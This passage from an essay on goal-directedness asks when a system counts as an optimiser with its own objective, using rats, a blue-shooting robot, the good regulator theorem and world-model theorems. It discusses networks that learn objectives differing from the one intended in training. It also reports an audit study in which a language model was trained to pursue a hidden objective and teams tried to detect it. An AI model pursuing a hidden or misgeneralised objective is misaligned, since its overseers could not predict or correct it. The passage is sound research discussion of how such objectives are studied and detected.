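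Suppose programmers reward a network for reaching doors in a maze, and every door in training is red. A network that searches for ways to reach doors and one that searches for ways to reach red things will do equally well. If the programmers then move both to a maze with blue doors and some red objects that aren't doors, the first will go to the doors and the second will go just as skilfully to the red objects. Someone who could read the networks' objectives could have predicted this difference, but no one could have predicted it from their behaviour in training, which was the same.

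Hubinger and colleagues compare this to evolution. Natural selection favours genes that spread, and most organisms, such as plants, just follow rules that selection has tuned. People search for ways to get what they want, which is not the spread of their genes, so some choose not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues stress that this is only an analogy, but it helps separate what shaped a system from what the system itself pursues. The causal definition tends to merge the two when it includes the process that created the system.

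*E. coli* and the habitual rat are not optimisers, because neither searches through options internally. The planning rat is an optimiser if it works out the value of pressing the lever and of pulling the chain, then takes the better action. But passing a devaluation test doesn't show that it does this, because a rat that worked by Dickinson's associative account would also pass. That rat would represent what a pellet is worth but wouldn't search through options, so it would meet only half of the definition of an optimiser. AIXI meets the full definition because it scores every possible plan.

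The definition is less clear about simple cases. A value learner presses the lever with the higher stored number, but it is unclear whether comparing two numbers counts as search. Hubinger and colleagues admit that no general, precise definition of an optimiser exists. They assume that search is enough to give a system coherent objectives, but say in a footnote that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient.

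### The robot that shoots blue things

Scott Alexander described a good test case in his 2011 essay "The Blue-Minimizing Robot". A robot moves around, scanning its surroundings with a camera, and fires a laser wherever the amount of blue passes a threshold. Anyone watching would say the robot's goal is to reduce the amount of blue in the world.

Alexander then puts the robot in a room where a grey projector produces a hologram of a blue object. The robot shoots the hologram, which has no effect, and ignores the projector. If it wanted to reduce the amount of blue, and understood projectors, it would shoot the projector. Alexander concludes that the robot isn't trying to minimise anything and is only carrying out its program.

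Dennett could reply that the robot has a different goal, such as shooting whatever looks blue. This describes the robot better, but it doesn't let us predict anything we couldn't already predict from the program. If the robot can shoot either the hologram or the projector, and the proposed goal is to reduce the amount of blue, it always takes the worse option, the hologram. Strangely, this consistency gives it an unsigned MEG score of 0.69 per shot, the same as for a robot that always shot the projector. By the causal definition, the robot is not an agent, because it would keep firing even if its laser turned things blue. Hubinger and colleagues would not call it an optimiser, because it only compares a colour reading with a threshold.

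Their condition gives the most sensible answer about this robot, but it leaves out systems that might behave very much as though they had a goal. Suppose a programmer gives the robot another rule, to shoot any projector near a hologram, and then adds rules for blue paint, tinted lenses and a thousand other cases. It would be very hard to stop the robot from removing blue things, yet the robot would still contain no objective and do no searching. The difference would matter in a situation that none of the rules covered. An optimiser that understood the situation could still find a way to remove the blue, but the robot could do so only by luck.

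The definition also assumes that one can distinguish an objective from the rest of the system. In *Goals and the Structure of Experience*, Amir, Tiomkin and Langdon (2025) question the usual separation between describing the world and evaluating it. They define a goal as a ranking of probability distributions over experiences, where an experience is a sequence of actions and observations. The agent then treats distributions that its goal ranks equally as the same state. For example, a hungry rat in a maze might treat all routes that are equally likely to lead to food as one state, whatever else lies along them. When thirsty, it might group the routes differently.

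If rats work this way, their preferences would affect everything they represented, and an experimenter looking for a neutral map with a separate list of values might not find one. The theory still requires a preference, because it derives the states from a ranking, but the experimenter should look for that ranking in how the rat represents its states.

An agent can also have an objective without being able to inspect it. Garcia (2024), in *Agents Need Not Know Their Purpose*, proposes an artificial agent that uses part of its utility function to score situations but can't examine that part. Nobody has tested the design. A rat that acts on a pellet's worth without representing itself is in a similar position.

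### Whether competence requires a model

The robot with a thousand rules raises the question of whether a system can become competent enough without representing anything. Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no explicit representation, because the world is its own best model. An animal that can look at an obstacle doesn't need to store a description of it.

Hubinger and colleagues give one reason to expect that training will favour search as tasks become more varied, and it resembles Schulz's argument about the cost of storing reactions. Suppose training has a budget of P units of effort for producing good behaviour in N different situations, each of which requires completely different behaviour. It can spend the budget on tuning the system's reactions, which divides the effort among the situations. Or it can spend f(x) units on building a search procedure that supplies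 x units of its own in whichever situation arises. The total for each situation is

(P − f(x)) / N + x.

If P is 100 and f(x) is x², for example, the best x is 1 when there are two situations and 5 when there are ten. With 20 or more, the best x is 10, which uses all of P. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. Its most doubtful assumption is that nothing the system learns about one situation helps in another. A rule such as "move away from large, fast things" works against many predators, and the more such rules there are, the weaker the case for search. Even where the argument works, it shows that search is more efficient, not that a system must have it.

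Roger Conant and Ross Ashby tried to prove something stronger in 1970. According to their "good regulator" theorem, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. A regulator is good in their sense if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible. A heating controller, for instance, might keep a room's temperature constant by running the heater on high in frost, on low in mild weather and not at all in summer.

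*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) points out that the theorem, under several strong assumptions, shows only that a good regulator must respond to each state of the system in a fixed way. Conant and Ashby call this set of responses a model, but the response could be the same for every state. If the walls are so thick that the weather makes no difference, a heater that is always on low regulates the room perfectly, and its one setting would count as a model of the weather. The theorem's standard for a good regulator is also predictability, not preference. A room that is always at 5 degrees is as predictable as one that is always at 20, so a regulator can meet this standard while keeping everyone in the room cold.

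### Recovering a world from a policy

Richens and colleagues prove a more convincing result, that an agent able to achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals must have learned a model of how its surroundings respond to its actions. They use "model" to mean the approximate probabilities that each action in each state leads to each other state.

Their assumptions are demanding. The agent's world has a finite number of states, the agent can see which one it is in, and it has at least two possible actions. It can get from any state to any other, and the probability that an action leads from one state to another never changes. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals or a choice between such sequences, and responds with a fixed policy for that goal. It needs to succeed only 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would, so if δ is 0.2, it must succeed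 at least 80% as often.

The proof works by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways, and seeing which it attempts. Suppose pressing a lever brings a pellet 80% of the time. The agent must turn left or right to commit to getting either more than k pellets from ten presses or no more than k. A perfect agent will choose "more than k" when k is 7, because its chance of getting at least eight pellets is about 68%. It will choose "no more than k" when k is 8, because its chance of getting at least nine is only about 38%. An observer who sees the agent's choice switch between k = 7 and k = 8 can infer that pressing the lever brings a pellet about 80% of the time, without seeing it pressed.

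If an action really leads to a given state with probability P, the error in the estimate is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

If the agent is perfect and P is one half, the maximum error is 0.1 when n is 51 and 0.01 when n is 5,001. Even an agent that does half as well as the best possible agent must have an accurate model if it can handle long enough sequences. In a simulated world with 20 states and five actions, Richens and colleagues recovered the probabilities with low average error from agents that failed completely at some goals, so the result may hold even when the assumptions aren't met exactly.

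The bound is useless for short sequences. For a rat that only has to press a lever and enter a food tray, n is 2, and the maximum error for a P of one half is 0.71, which allows any estimate from 0 to 1. Richens and colleagues also prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate results of its actions need not have learned the probabilities. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to the bacterium or the habitual rat. The planning rat is closer to what the theorem describes, but nobody has shown that it can follow long sequences of arbitrary instructions, and it can't see everything that matters in its surroundings. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) claims to extend the result to agents that see only part of their world.

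"Contain" also has a weak meaning here. Richens and colleagues show that someone could work out the model from the policy, but not that the agent uses the model to plan or stores it in a separate part. An observer could likewise rank all ten foods from the table of pairs in the earlier food-choosing device, though the device never uses a ranking. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), the meaning of "world model" remains ambiguous, and one can view even a policy for acting as implicitly containing one.

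The theorem concerns knowledge of how the world works, not preferences. The agent receives its goals from outside, one at a time. To respond correctly, something in it must register which goal it has received, but it need not favour any goal over another or have any goal when nobody supplies one. A taxi driver who can reach any address must know the streets, but nobody could infer from this where the driver would like to go. Richens and colleagues describe their result as completing a set of three. Planning derives a policy from a model and a goal, inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from a model and a policy, and their method derives a model from a policy and a goal. To learn what the agent itself prefers, an observer would still have to infer its goals from its behaviour, which requires assumptions about how the agent plans.

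Looking inside a system might reduce the need for such assumptions, and researchers can examine an artificial network far more completely than a brain. In 2025 Thomas Bush and others studied a network that had learned to play Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets, without a built-in model of the game. They found internal signals for where it was going to push the boxes, and altering those signals changed its moves. This is good evidence of a plan, but not of a ranking of outcomes. In the same year, Samuel Marks and others at the AI company Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using evidence that included the training data and the model's internal activity. This shows that people can find out what a network has learned to pursue, but not that the network contains a separate objective and searches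 for ways to achieve it. Earlier, Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, trained a classifier to tell from a language model's internal activity whether its training had scored one word fragment in each text or all of them. They propose this as a step towards measuring goal-directedness, but a network can carry traces of its training without representing any goal. A closer equivalent of the devaluation experiment would alter one internal state that seemed to represent an outcome's value, leave the network's knowledge of its surroundings unchanged, and check whether every action leading to that outcome became less likely.
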